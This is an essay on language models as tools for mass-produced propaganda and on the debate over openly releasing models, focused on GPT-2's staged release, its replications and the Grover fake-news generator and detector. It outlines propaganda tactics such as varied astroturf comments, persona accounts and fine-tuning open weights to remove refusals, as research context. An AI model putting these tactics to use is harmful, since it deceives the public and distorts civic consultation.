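# Mass-produced persuasion by language models and the case against open release

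## What a scalable epistemic attack is, and what openness in AI research means

A scalable epistemic attack is the use of a language model, a program trained to predict and produce text, to mass-produce writing or conversation meant to distort what many people believe. "Epistemic" means related to knowledge and belief, and "scalable" means that an attacker can go from a hundred messages to a million without hiring proportionally more writers. OpenAI withheld its language model GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared such attacks. This broke with the field's custom of publishing work in full, and researchers have argued since then over whether the risk of propaganda justifies keeping a model closed.

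"Scalable epistemic attack" is a descriptive phrase rather than a settled technical term. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) uses it in passing for one of the safety concerns that put pressure on norms of openness. Other papers use different terms for overlapping ideas. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes "swarms" of coordinated AI-controlled accounts. *Adversarial Social Epistemology for Assemblies of Humans and Large Language Models* (Moldoveanu and Baum, 2026) proposes a broader field, the study of how speakers exploit the testimony, certification and tacit trust that normally make public statements believable.

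The best-established related concept is the influence operation, which Goldstein and colleagues define as a covert or deceptive effort to influence the opinions of a target audience. Their definition does not require the message to be false. A foreign agency that posts accurate crime statistics while posing as local residents is running an influence operation, because it deceives readers about who is speaking. Governments ran such operations long before language models existed, so we need to ask what the models add.

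### What a model adds

Goldstein and colleagues at OpenAI, Stanford and Georgetown sort the ways language models could change propaganda into actors, behaviour and content, following the disinformation researcher Camille François. Cheaper text could bring in new actors and favour firms that sell propaganda for hire. These firms often look like ordinary marketing agencies, so a developer that screens its customers might well accept them. Behaviour could change as campaigns grow, testing messages on several platforms gets cheaper, and tactics such as one-on-one chatbots become possible. Content could improve most for propagandists who know little of their target's language or culture. The group offered these as possibilities, though amateurs had already tried some of them. In 2019 a Harvard medical student submitted comments written by GPT-2 to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme,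 and volunteers could not tell them from comments by people.

Cost is the simplest mechanism. Suppose a firm pays people $20 an hour to write short posts, and each person writes ten an hour. A thousand posts cost $2,000. If a model drafts the posts instead, and an employee reads a hundred drafts an hour and keeps one in four, the employee must read 4,000 drafts to get a thousand usable posts. That takes 40 hours and costs $800, plus a little for running the model.

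Goldstein and colleagues compare the costs in general terms. Let *w* be the hourly wage, *h* the number of posts a person writes in an hour, *r* the number of drafts a person reviews in an hour, *p* the share of drafts good enough to use, and *c* the machine cost of one draft. Then *n* posts cost *nw/h* by hand and (*n/p*)(*c* + *w/r*) with a model. When *c* is close to zero, the model is cheaper whenever *r/h* is greater than 1/*p*. If a fifth of the drafts are usable, the model is cheaper as long as a person can review more than five drafts in the time it takes to write one post. Almost all of the remaining cost is wages for reviewing drafts. An operator who can tolerate some nonsense can skip the review and pay only for computation.

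Language models also make it easy to vary a message, which would help an operator even if the text were no cheaper to produce. Platforms have caught many networks because their accounts posted identical or nearly identical messages, known as copypasta. Suppose an operator wants to submit 3,000 objections to a wind farm in a county's public consultation. One paragraph pasted under 3,000 names is easy to spot. A model can write one objection as a retired fisherman worried about noise and another as a hotel owner worried about bookings, with no sentence in common. Detectors must then rely on other clues, such as when the accounts post, and readers may not notice anything unusual. In a field experiment that Goldstein and colleagues describe, Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 American state legislators. Students wrote half of the emails, and GPT-3, GPT-2's successor,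 wrote the other half. On some topics the legislators answered GPT-3's emails slightly less often, and on others the response rates were indistinguishable.

A model can also hold a conversation. Suppose a father asks in a parenting forum whether a vaccine is safe. An account run by a model could reply within seconds, ask how old his daughter is, grant that some of his worries are reasonable, and return the next evening to answer his latest doubt. A human propagandist could keep up a handful of such exchanges, while a model could hold thousands. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay on a web forum, treats personal interaction time as the main bottleneck on persuasion today. It argues that friends and spouses probably shape opinions far more than advertisements do, but no campaign can provide every voter with such a relationship. The essay is sceptical about short messages, noting that political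 canvassing in the United States seems to have small effects and that only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. If both points are right, long conversations could matter even where mass posting does little.

Finally, one operator can pose as many people. In a town's Facebook group, a single program could run accounts for a nurse, a bus driver and a disappointed supporter of the mayor, each of whom comes round over several weeks to the view that the council rigged a vote. Readers who would dismiss one accusation may give weight to three that look independent, which is why Schroeder and colleagues put false consensus made by groups of AI agents near the centre of their warning. The need for local knowledge may still limit such campaigns. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of the threat in Africa, describes mixed teams of people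 and machines as more likely than fully autonomous campaigns, because effective operations depend on networks with local roots.

### Changing beliefs, flooding channels and wearing down trust

An attacker may use all this text for different purposes, most obviously to change people's beliefs. In the 1980s the Soviet Union spread the claim that the United States government had made HIV in a laboratory, and Goldstein and colleagues cite a 2005 study in which 27% of African Americans still believed it. Evidence this clear is rare. Researchers mostly count clicks and shares, which are poor measures of influence, and studies with better measures have sometimes found no effect. When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran its Twitter operation in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and Schroeder and colleagues report no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

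The aim of flooding a channel is to bury an unwelcome story, or to fill an official inbox until the staff cannot find the real letters. This can work even if nobody believes the messages, so quality matters much less. The operator can skip the expensive human review, and a mediocre model can be good enough.

A campaign can wear down trust even after it is exposed. Once people know that fake accounts are common, they may start to doubt real ones. Goldstein and colleagues cite experiments by John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow, who found that teaching people about deepfakes, or fabricated videos, made them more likely to think that real videos were fake. Politicians can exploit the same doubt by dismissing genuine recordings of themselves. Public warnings about machine-made propaganda could therefore add to the distrust that such a campaign aims to create.

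An experiment that asks people for their opinions before and after they read a message measures only belief change. A small effect would be reassuring about persuasion, but it would provide little evidence about flooding or distrust.

### What a research group can publish

A machine-learning group that releases a model can share several things, and some help an attacker much more than others.

| Output | What it is | What it gives an attacker |
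|---|---|---|
| Paper | An account of the method and the results | Evidence that the method works, and a starting point for a skilled and well-funded group |
| Code | The programs that prepare the data and train or run the model | Months of saved engineering, though training still needs data and computing power |
| Data | The text from which the model learned | Raw material for a new model, or examples for adapting an existing one |
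| Weights | The numbers that the model learned in training | A working model to run in private and alter at will |
| Hosted access | Use of the model through the developer's own service | Text on request, while the developer can watch the use and close the account |

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, distinguish mainly between outputs that let someone use an existing model (weights and hosted access) and outputs that help someone build one (papers, code, data and computing power). They count a paper as a form of release. In principle, a rich organisation could fully reproduce a model from a detailed enough paper, but in practice papers leave out too much.

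Weights deserve the most attention. They specify the strength of the connections in the model's neural network, and there may be billions of them. Finding them is the expensive part of making a model. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours of processor time, worth about $6 million at early 2024 cloud prices. Anyone who downloads the weights avoids that cost. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on chosen examples, for instance to make it imitate a particular newspaper or stop refusing harmful requests. The developer cannot see what happens on a private machine and cannot recall the copies.

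With hosted access, the developer can forbid political messaging, limit the volume of requests and ban offenders. These measures only help if the developer notices the abuse, which can be hard because a request for a hundred angry comments about a tax could come from a propagandist or a novelist. Kapoor and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that closed models are inherently safe.

The research output that helps an attacker most depends on the attacker. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes a "Goldilocks zone" of actors who are capable enough to apply a piece of research but could not have produced it themselves. A strong laboratory that lacks only one idea gains most from the scientific insight, while weaker programmers gain most from code. Weights are most useful to people who could run a model but could not afford to train one,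 a group that plausibly includes many small propaganda outfits.

### Why openness became the custom

AI researchers inherited open publication from science rather than adopting it after weighing the risk of misuse. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, draws on 42 interviews with people in the field to explain how the practice works. Researchers typically change something about how a model learns, measure the result on standard tests and report it at a conference. Others want to check the claim, and they use the code much as they would a biologist's notebook. If retraining the model would take weeks and cost thousands of dollars, they expect the weights as well, since no description of a model is as good as the model itself. They then build on the work. Careers also depend on this system, because employers judge researchers by their publications. Google and Facebook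 kept some datasets to themselves, but sharing was the default, and Shevlane finds that this default did not specifically account for risks to society.

There is also a political argument for openness, which has grown stronger as models have spread into daily life. The owner of a closed model alone decides what it may write, while open weights let others choose differently. Kapoor and colleagues list this spread of the power to decide among the main benefits of openness, along with competition, innovation and outside scrutiny. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to a technology company. A researcher can use an open model to repeat an experiment years later, after a company would have retired a hosted version. Kapoor and colleagues also note limits to these benefits. For instance, weights do not reveal what was in the training data, and some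 research on bias requires that information.

The philosophical concept of an information hazard challenges this presumption in favour of sharing. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines it as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Working instructions for building a machine that writes fake news fit this definition, although fake news itself does not, because it is false. Bostrom distinguishes hazardous data, such as a weapon's blueprint, from hazardous ideas, and observes that merely showing that something is possible can help imitators.

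### The argument for restricting release

The argument for withholding a language model over fears of mass-produced persuasion depends on six premises. The release decisions, propaganda campaigns, experiments and company rules from 2019 to 2026 each test one or more of them.

1. The model makes deceptive text cheaper or more persuasive. Either is enough. A model that writes no better than a bored employee still passes if it costs far less.

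2. Producing text is what limits attackers. Goldstein and colleagues observe that a propagandist also needs a way to distribute the text and an audience that takes it in. If the scarce things are credible accounts and readers' attention, cheap text buys little.

3. Release gives the ability to people who would otherwise lack it, and nobody can undo it. The comparison matters a great deal here. An attacker with open weights may have gained a lot over writing by hand and very little over a hosted service with lax rules.

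4. Others will not soon reproduce a withheld model. Goldstein and colleagues see a collective action problem, since restriction works only if most developers join in and each has a commercial reason not to. OpenAI, in its summary of their work, expected propagandists to turn to open-source models even if the most advanced ones stayed private. Shevlane and Dafoe resist the excuse that someone else will publish anyway. They want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make.

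5. Release helps attackers more than defenders. In computer security, publishing a flaw often helps defenders, because programmers can write a repair within weeks and send it to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that this carries over to AI that imitates people. Trust in a familiar voice is useful and old, and no software update will replace it. Defenders can use a published model to build detectors, but attackers can train their own models to evade them.

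6. The harm avoided outweighs the benefits of openness lost. These include the checking of results, shared progress and the spread of power, and restriction also strengthens the few companies that hold the best models.

Premises 1 to 3 together concern what Kapoor and colleagues call marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what attackers could do without it. They examined seven studies of misuse, on subjects from disinformation to biological weapons, and judged the risk analysis incomplete in six. Their conclusion was that those studies could not establish how much open models had added to the dangers, not that the dangers were imaginary. Premise 6 is even harder to test. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave the wider benefits of science out of their framework, and Kapoor and colleagues say that theirs offers no way to trade off benefits against risks, so the final weighing is a matter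 of judgement.

Each of the six premises can hold in part. If a rival reproduces a withheld model after nine months, the developer has still delayed its spread by nine months, and it matters what platforms and researchers did in that time. If text is only one of several things that limit attackers, cheaper text still helps them somewhat. But each weakness in the first five premises reduces the harm that restriction can prevent, without reducing the benefits of openness.

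## GPT-2: the first language model withheld over fears of mass-produced text

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, a laboratory in San Francisco, announced GPT-2 but declined to publish the full version. It published that version nine months later, and by then three other groups had put models of roughly the same size online. The episode is an unusually clear test of premise 4, that others will not soon reproduce a withheld model, because OpenAI said in advance what it was holding back and why, and several of the people who copied GPT-2 later explained themselves in interviews.

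### The announcement

GPT-2 was trained only to predict the next word, using 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. Given two sentences about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued with a news story in which a Dr Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz explores the valley. No earlier model had sustained a story so well, although GPT-2 mistakenly described the unicorns as having four horns.

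OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that GPT-2 sometimes repeated itself or described fires burning under water, and that users usually needed a few tries to get a good sample. On subjects that were common in its training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, about half of the samples were reasonable. At that rate, a propagandist would need to review only about two drafts for each usable post.

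OpenAI named four misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam or phishing messages. It published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it, but held back the training data, training code and larger versions. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

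OpenAI also admitted that some researchers could reproduce the model and publish it. It claimed only that withholding GPT-2 would limit the number of organisations able to do so at first, and give the field time to discuss what such models would mean. Its argument therefore needed only a fairly weak version of premise 4, in which copies arrive late enough for the delay to be useful.

### How OpenAI settled on this risk

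OpenAI's staff played with GPT-2 internally during 2018, and Shevlane interviewed some of them, identifying them by pseudonyms. A senior staff member recalled colleagues asking him not to release the model before the American midterm elections that November. Around New Year, he used it to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and the samples he posted alarmed his colleagues.

OpenAI had other motives besides preventing misuse. The same man said that OpenAI wanted to take a stance and depart from the default, because he expected the field to need different publishing habits within about five years and thought the field had to start practising them. OpenAI's staff also wanted to frame the debate before Google did. In January 2019 Google researchers had listed writing long, realistic articles among the exciting uses of a related model, and OpenAI's staff expected Google to say little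 about the dangers.

Shevlane concludes from GPT-2 and two later cases that laboratories started with what they could control and then focused on the risks those controls could address, rather than starting with the gravest risks and looking for ways to control them. For example, a large language model can also classify, search and summarise text, which makes it useful for surveillance. But Google had already published BERT, which did these things about as well, so withholding GPT-2 on those grounds would have achieved little. OpenAI emphasised machine-written deception because GPT-2 could write fluently and published models could not. Some of its staff also worried about humanity's survival once machines became far more capable, but a release schedule for GPT-2 could do nothing about that directly.

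This makes OpenAI's focus on propaganda weak evidence that propaganda was the worst thing people could do with a language model, though it doesn't mean the fear was insincere.

### Four releases in nine months

In February OpenAI promised only that it would discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it adopted what it called staged release, a plan to publish a family of models from smallest to largest and study the effects after each step.

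| Month in 2019 | Size of the version released | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | A large set of sample outputs and part of the training data |
| August | 774 million | A model contract for sharing unreleased models, and a technical report |
| November | 1,558 million | Code, and a report on the whole experiment |

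(OpenAI's earliest posts give the first three sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

The likelihood that others would build similar models influenced these decisions from the start. When OpenAI released the second model in May, it said that many others could already train something similar. It also considered how easily different users could get coherent text from each model size, how much human work producing the text still took, and how strong the demand was for harmless uses. By November, the case for release based on others' ability to build such models was much stronger. OpenAI's *GPT-2: 1.5B release* (2019) conceded that others had published larger language models since August. OpenAI had kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

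In the meantime OpenAI shared the unreleased versions with four university groups. Cornell studied how easily machine-written disinformation deceives people, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how terrorists and extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for biases in the model's output. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise text from versions of GPT-2 trained further on a particular subject. The partners were not allowed to share the model or use it for anything else.

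Only four groups had early access, and most academics had to wait for each public release like everybody else. One of Shevlane's interviewees at OpenAI remembered a colleague pointing out in April 2019 that the company had nowhere near enough research to make good decisions.

### How convincing the text was

The Cornell study bore most directly on premise 1, that a model makes deceptive text cheaper or more persuasive. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain had GPT-2 continue a New York Times article, chose the better continuations by hand, and asked people whether the stories were credible. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group had judged the synthetic articles credible, against 83% for real ones. The results by model size were more informative. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's output credible about 66% of the time and the two larger versions' output credible about 75% of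 the time, close to the real article's score.

Kreps and McCain picked samples by hand to imitate a disinformation office, where an employee generates several drafts and keeps the good ones. An employee who discards enough drafts can get a passable article out of a weak model, so the percentages measure the combined work of model and editor. Much of the credibility seems to have come from the editor's selection. The 355-million-parameter version had been public since May, and a propagandist willing to sort through its drafts would have lost only about nine percentage points of credibility by using it.

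In a follow-up study, Kreps and McCain showed people text that nobody had hand-picked and computed a credibility score out of ten. The 355-million version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Most of the gain came between the 355-million and 774-million versions, and OpenAI counted the small final difference as a reason to release the full model. The two studies use different scales, so their scores can't be used to measure how much the hand-picking had added. The follow-up did establish that the larger models could produce fairly credible text without an editor, which matters more for mass production than the quality of the best sample.

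Neither study measured whether anyone changed their mind. A reader can find an article about a foreign crisis credible and still keep the same opinions.

### Who might attack, and who was visible

OpenAI sorted potential attackers into three tiers. The lowest consisted of people with little skill or money who act out of ideology or curiosity. The middle tier covered people with moderate programming skills who could build a malicious product, such as a spam generator. The top tier covered advanced persistent threats, the security term for skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as those that work for states.

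OpenAI's staff monitored the kinds of public forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. They found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, which followed press coverage of the February announcement and had declined by May. The people involved showed little understanding of machine learning. At the final release, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had not found them writing code or instructions for this or carrying it out.

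This was reassuring about the lower two tiers but revealed little about the top one, since an intelligence agency does not discuss its plans on a public forum. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Until August the public also had only the two smallest versions, so most of the monitoring could not show what attackers would have done with the full model. The lack of much activity on the forums could mean that the full model was harmless or that withholding it had prevented harm.

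The policy could only stop attackers who could run a model but not train one, so it couldn't stop states, which could train their own. OpenAI acknowledged this limit in November, when it noted that motivated actors can replicate language models without waiting for their release.

### What a copy cost

The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, used public information to estimate the cost of reproducing the model. OpenAI's previous model had needed eight graphics processors for a month. GPT-2 had ten times as many parameters, so Howard assumed it would need 80 processors for a month. A rented server with eight processors cost $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, so ten servers would cost roughly $50,000. He doubled this figure to allow for trial and error. Alternatively, a group could buy a machine with eight processors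 for about $20,000 and train the model over ten months.

Howard, who had helped develop the techniques behind such models, expected a successful copy to take at least a couple of months, and he welcomed the delay. But he thought the most serious threat was a foreign government trying to swing an election, and a government could easily afford a bill of $100,000.

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, became the first person to announce that he had reproduced the full model. He wrote that he would publish it unless someone talked him out of it. He told Shevlane that he had assumed OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed, and that its warnings had made the project more attractive. The work took him about 200 hours. He estimated that OpenAI's published code gave him 80% of what he needed. Google gave him free use of computers worth about $43,000.

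OpenAI's head of policy, Jack Clark, and two of the model's developers spoke with Leahy the day after he emailed them. Clark described possible misuses in more detail than the announcement had, citing Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy took the dangers more seriously afterwards but still planned to publish. He then spoke with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that studies how to make superintelligent machines safe. Shlegeris granted that releasing GPT-2 would probably do little harm, but he argued that researchers would one day build something truly dangerous and would by then need a habit of letting one another be cautious. This persuaded Leahy at once, because he did not want to become famous as the first person to break such a norm.

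Leahy gave up less by his decision than it seemed, because his copy turned out to be weaker than even the smallest version OpenAI had already published. The lead developer of Grover, a rival model trained to write fake news, thought Leahy had got nearly everything right and mainly needed more data and time.

A group at Brown University succeeded two months later. On 20 August, OpenAI had said that nobody had yet publicly released a model of the full size. Two days later, Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and colleagues announced in *OpenGPT-2* that they had trained one and put the weights online. Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students with no previous experience of language modelling. The group rebuilt the training data using OpenAI's method of collecting web pages that Reddit users had recommended, and adapted code from Grover. They valued the computing for one training run at about $50,000,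 the same as Howard's original figure, which he later doubled. On standard tests, their model was generally a little worse than OpenAI's full model and better than the 774-million-parameter version.

Gokaslan and colleagues wanted to show that OpenAI's strategy rested on the false assumption that copying GPT-2 required rare expertise. They also argued that large models were the best available tools for countering machine-written text. A smaller complaint, which may matter as much, was that they had tried several times without success to reach GPT-2's developers with technical questions. The restriction helped to produce the copy that made it ineffective, since the students, according to Shevlane, had originally wanted to study OpenAI's own model and could not get access to it.

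Google gave free computing to Leahy, the Brown students and the Grover team. Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google sells time on its own brand of processor, and that for a while these processors were by far the easiest way to train a model of this kind, so every published copy advertised them. After Leahy attracted attention, Google's staff asked the Brown students to release their model quietly.

In September the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters that users could steer more easily than GPT-2. For instance, they could request text in the style of a Reddit forum about conspiracy theories. The Grover team released its largest model the same month, arguing that comparable models were already public.

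### Who waited

Other organisations did hold back. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none of them had yet published a copy of the full model. The language software company Hugging Face said it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. AI21, an Israeli company, thought people were exaggerating the risk of fake news but followed OpenAI's lead out of respect. The chipmaker NVIDIA trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and published the code without the weights. An interviewee at OpenAI said NVIDIA withheld the weights for fear of bad publicity.

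Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that a malicious actor would have had to wait about four to seven months to download something similar to the full model. The Brown release came a little over six months into the staged release. The last eleven weeks of OpenAI's schedule, between the Brown release and OpenAI's own release in November, gave almost no protection, since anyone could already get a model of that quality.

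Premise 4 held for about half a year, when replicating the model cost roughly as much as a new luxury car. Companies with managers, lawyers and press offices were fairly willing to wait, even when they doubted the danger, but students had less to lose. Shevlane also points to the structure of the field, where hundreds of organisations publish, careers depend on papers, and each new model differs only slightly from the last.

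### One publisher is enough

In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg gave the name "unilateralist's curse" to the problem that OpenAI later faced. It arises when any one of several parties can take a step that affects everyone, and they disagree about whether it would do good. The most optimistic party then decides for all of them. Even if every party means well and judges carefully, the one that acts is likely to have underestimated the harm.

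The risk that someone will publish a harmful model grows with the number of groups able to do so. Suppose that publishing a model would do more harm than good, and that each of *n* groups has an independent chance *p* of concluding the opposite. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 5%, five groups give a 23% chance of publication and twenty groups give 64%. Real groups read the same arguments and talk to one another, so their errors are not independent, but adding groups still raises the chance. Cheaper training increases *n*, as did Google's free computing.

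Members of a group can guard against the curse by giving weight to the judgement of others who could have acted but did not. Leahy came close to doing this. He announced his plan before carrying it out, asked for objections and changed his mind when he heard a good one. Salesforce consulted the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and nonprofits, but the Partnership's staff made no recommendation. Salesforce's researchers did not contact OpenAI's policy team.

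The unilateralist's curse is an argument against publication only if publication is harmful. If the Brown group was right that an open copy would help defenders more than attackers, then it corrected an excess of caution, and the field was lucky that somebody acted. The lack of visible misuse gives that reading some support. The curse does explain why agreement among most laboratories was not enough, since any one laboratory could publish a model that the others withheld, and publication could not be undone.

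### The quarrel over the decision

Many researchers thought OpenAI was withholding the model for publicity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, objected that journalists had tried the full model before academics could, and that headlines about a robot apocalypse followed. The EFF also noted that OpenAI had published a short list of general dangers instead of a rigorous assessment. Critics could also point to GPT-2's modest progress on some tests. One measures perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. GPT-2 scored 17.5 on a collection of Wikipedia articles, compared with the previous record of 18.3.

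The same measure could support the opposite view, since GPT-2 lowered the perplexity from 99 to 8.6 on a test that requires a model to follow a long passage. Howard agreed with the critics that the method was not new but thought they had missed the point, because showing that something can be done is often the most important step. Shevlane identifies one reason the suspicion of hype was also hard for OpenAI to answer. A new and powerful ability both earns scientific credit and creates risk, so a laboratory cannot warn of the risk without appearing to claim the credit. OpenAI was also raising money in 2019, which made the suspicion harder to dispel.

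The complaint about excluding academics has held up better. The EFF wanted OpenAI to give researchers the full model so that they could study the dangers and look for remedies. OpenAI's policy staff said in Shevlane's interviews that computer scientists could help with technical questions such as detection but had little idea how someone might use a model to topple a government. That gap in their knowledge was a poor reason to exclude them, though it was a good reason to bring in other experts as well, and OpenAI did bring in a few. Shevlane doubts that research access would have solved the problem of misuse, but he concludes that offering so little of it weakened the policy, partly because researchers who were refused the model built their own. OpenAI later addressed this problem by offering hosted access to GPT-3.

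Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, made a principled case for openness in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He argued that secrecy suits destructive technologies but not deceptive ones. Knowing about Photoshop makes people doubt a strange photograph, whereas knowing about nuclear weapons does not protect them from fallout. Stalin could erase his enemies from pictures because few viewers knew that this was possible. On this view, the best defence against machine-written text is to make the public familiar with it. Zhang accepted a short delay for especially dangerous models if the developer committed to a release date.

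Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, answered in the same magazine with *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He wrote that people mostly tell one another things in words and use pictures to back them up. His main worry was astroturfing, the manufacture of fake grassroots support. In an earlier campaign against American net neutrality rules, near-identical wording had given away the fake comments, but GPT-2 could word each one differently. Knowing that machines write some of the comments under an article does not help readers much, because they may still be unable to tell which ones. The remedies he considered, such as verifying every user's identity or trusting only a close circle, would each damage something people value about the internet.

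Zelikman conceded that someone would probably publish a copy within a few months, and that governments and large companies could build their own. He supported OpenAI mainly because GPT-2 gave the field a low-stakes case to practise on. Shlegeris had used the same argument with Leahy. The argument holds despite the copies and the lack of misuse, because practice can be worthwhile even when the feared harm doesn't occur.

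The argument that withholding GPT-2 was a useful rehearsal is hard to test, and people can also draw the wrong lesson from a rehearsal. Some researchers feared that people would stop listening if laboratories raised the alarm over every new model. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) thought that large companies would come to see secrecy as respectable, and that research would come to resemble an arms race. It also rejected the phrase "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security. In that field, the phrase implies that a flaw is published after it has been fixed, but no fix could protect society from plausible text, and in February 2019 OpenAI had set no date for publishing the full model.

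OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 had some influence on other companies. Microsoft trained a model with 17 billion parameters in early 2020 and did not release the weights. An OpenAI interviewee told Shevlane that the reason was concern about machine-written text. Google withheld the weights of a chatbot at about the same time, citing safety and bias. But these companies made their decisions quietly, and the researchers involved did not give Shevlane interviews, so it is hard to tell how much the companies were motivated by a new norm of caution rather than by ordinary worry about the press or the wish to keep a valuable model to themselves.

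### Clark's view five years later

In June 2024, Jack Clark, by then at the AI company Anthropic, published an essay looking back on the decision. The programmer Simon Willison quotes its central admission in *GPT-2 five years later* (2024). Clark still believed that forecasts based on a good understanding of the technology tend to come true at some point, but he thought people in his position had a poor record of predicting the timing, scale and severity of harms. He called this a big problem for anyone who uses an imagined future risk to justify action now.

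In 2019, OpenAI named plausible misuses of GPT-2, but its monitoring found almost none of them during the months it held the model back. A delay is only useful if it covers the period when the harm would otherwise occur, so a forecaster who is right about the danger but wrong about the date can delay a release for no benefit. Willison says that by 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for around $20, about 1/2,500 of the Brown group's estimate, and could download much larger ones.

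Clark had argued early on that governments should regulate the training of large models, and the experience made him more careful about that too. He warned that governments rarely give up powers once they have them, so a rule based on a mistaken forecast may stay in force after the forecast proves wrong. He stood by one recommendation from the original announcement, that governments should systematically track what AI systems can do and how they spread through society. *GPT2, Five Years On*, an online discussion of his essay, includes an argument that this advice has aged better than the rest because disputes over AI policy often come down to different assumptions about how fast particular abilities will improve. Having more people measure those abilities would be useful whichever assumption turned out to be right.

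## Grover: releasing a fake-news generator so that others can detect it

In the spring of 2019, while OpenAI was holding back the larger versions of GPT-2, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a model designed to write fake news. They argued that sharing it was the best defence. In their tests, the model that was best at writing fake articles was also best at recognising them, which suggested that defenders need the same weights as attackers. If so, this counts against premise 5, that release helps attackers more than defenders.

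### How Grover writes an article

GPT-2 continues whatever text it receives, so a propagandist would struggle to keep its output on message. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) introduced Grover, a generator that is easier to steer. Grover treats a news article as five fields: the website, the date, the authors, the headline and the body. The team hid some of each article's fields and trained Grover to fill them in from the rest. A user who wants an anti-vaccine story in the style of the New York Times can enter the paper's web address, a date and a headline linking vaccines to autism. Grover writes the body, invents an author, and can then replace the headline with one that fits the article better.

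The largest Grover model had the same design as the full GPT-2 and the same number of parameters, 1.5 billion. Its training data was 120 gigabytes of news from 5,000 websites. Collecting the data cost $10,000, and training took two weeks and cost about $25,000.

The team paid online workers to rate 100 articles of each of four kinds: real news, real propaganda, and Grover's versions of both. Grover's news scored lower than real news, but its propaganda scored higher than the human-written propaganda, with 2.42 out of 3 for trustworthiness against 2.19. The workers were judging whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, which depends largely on style. Grover was trained on news sites, so it may have given crude propaganda the tone of a newspaper. It also strayed from the headline slightly more often than human propagandists did, a drawback for anyone who wants to spread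 a precise message.

### Why Grover could recognise its own writing

Zellers and colleagues tested detection by assuming a platform that had plenty of genuine news but few fake articles from any one attacker, most of them from accounts it had already closed. They trained each detector on 5,000 articles by Grover and 5,000 by people. The largest Grover, adapted to label articles instead of writing them, correctly classified 92% of new articles, compared with 73% for the best detectors based on other models.

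Part of that gap came from size, since the largest Grover had about four times as many parameters as any rival. Grover's lead was smaller among detectors of roughly 355 million parameters, where it scored 79.5%, compared with 70% for GPT-2 and 68% for Google's BERT. Accuracy exceeded 98% when the detector was larger than the generator and fell below 81% when it was smaller.

The team attributes this to how a model picks its words. At each step, the model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability. If it draws from the whole list, it sometimes picks an odd word and must then continue from that mistake, so long texts drift away from human writing. Nucleus sampling prevents much of this by keeping only the likeliest words, for instance those that together make up 96% of the probability. But people sometimes use words outside this shortened list. If each word a person writes has a 96% chance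 of being on it, the chance that 100 words in a row are all on it is 0.96^100, or about 1.7%, whereas every word in Grover's text is on it. A detector that assigns the same probabilities to words can detect that the unlikely ones are missing, but a different model would cut the list off at a different point.

This advantage shrank when the detector had seen few of the attacker's articles. A detector trained on between 16 and 256 articles from the largest Grover did about as well as chance. Adding thousands of articles from a smaller Grover raised its accuracy to around 78%. Access to a related model helped, but it did not replace examples from the attacker's own model.

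### The case for sharing the weights

Rowan Zellers, the lead developer, defended the release in *Why We Released Grover* (The Gradient, 2019). He thought Grover could do little damage, because it needed a lot of human direction and software could easily spot its articles. He also argued that a serious adversary could afford to train a larger model anyway, and that researchers needed the weights to study attacks and to turn the model into a detector. He expected that a restricted online version would either fail to prevent misuse or hamper research.

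The team published the smaller versions and sent the largest to more than 30 research groups that applied for it, then made it public that September. Zellers was unhappy with this because his team had made up the rules for vetting applicants alone. He wanted the field to agree on common norms, and suggested that reviewers might vote on whether to publish a model's weights.

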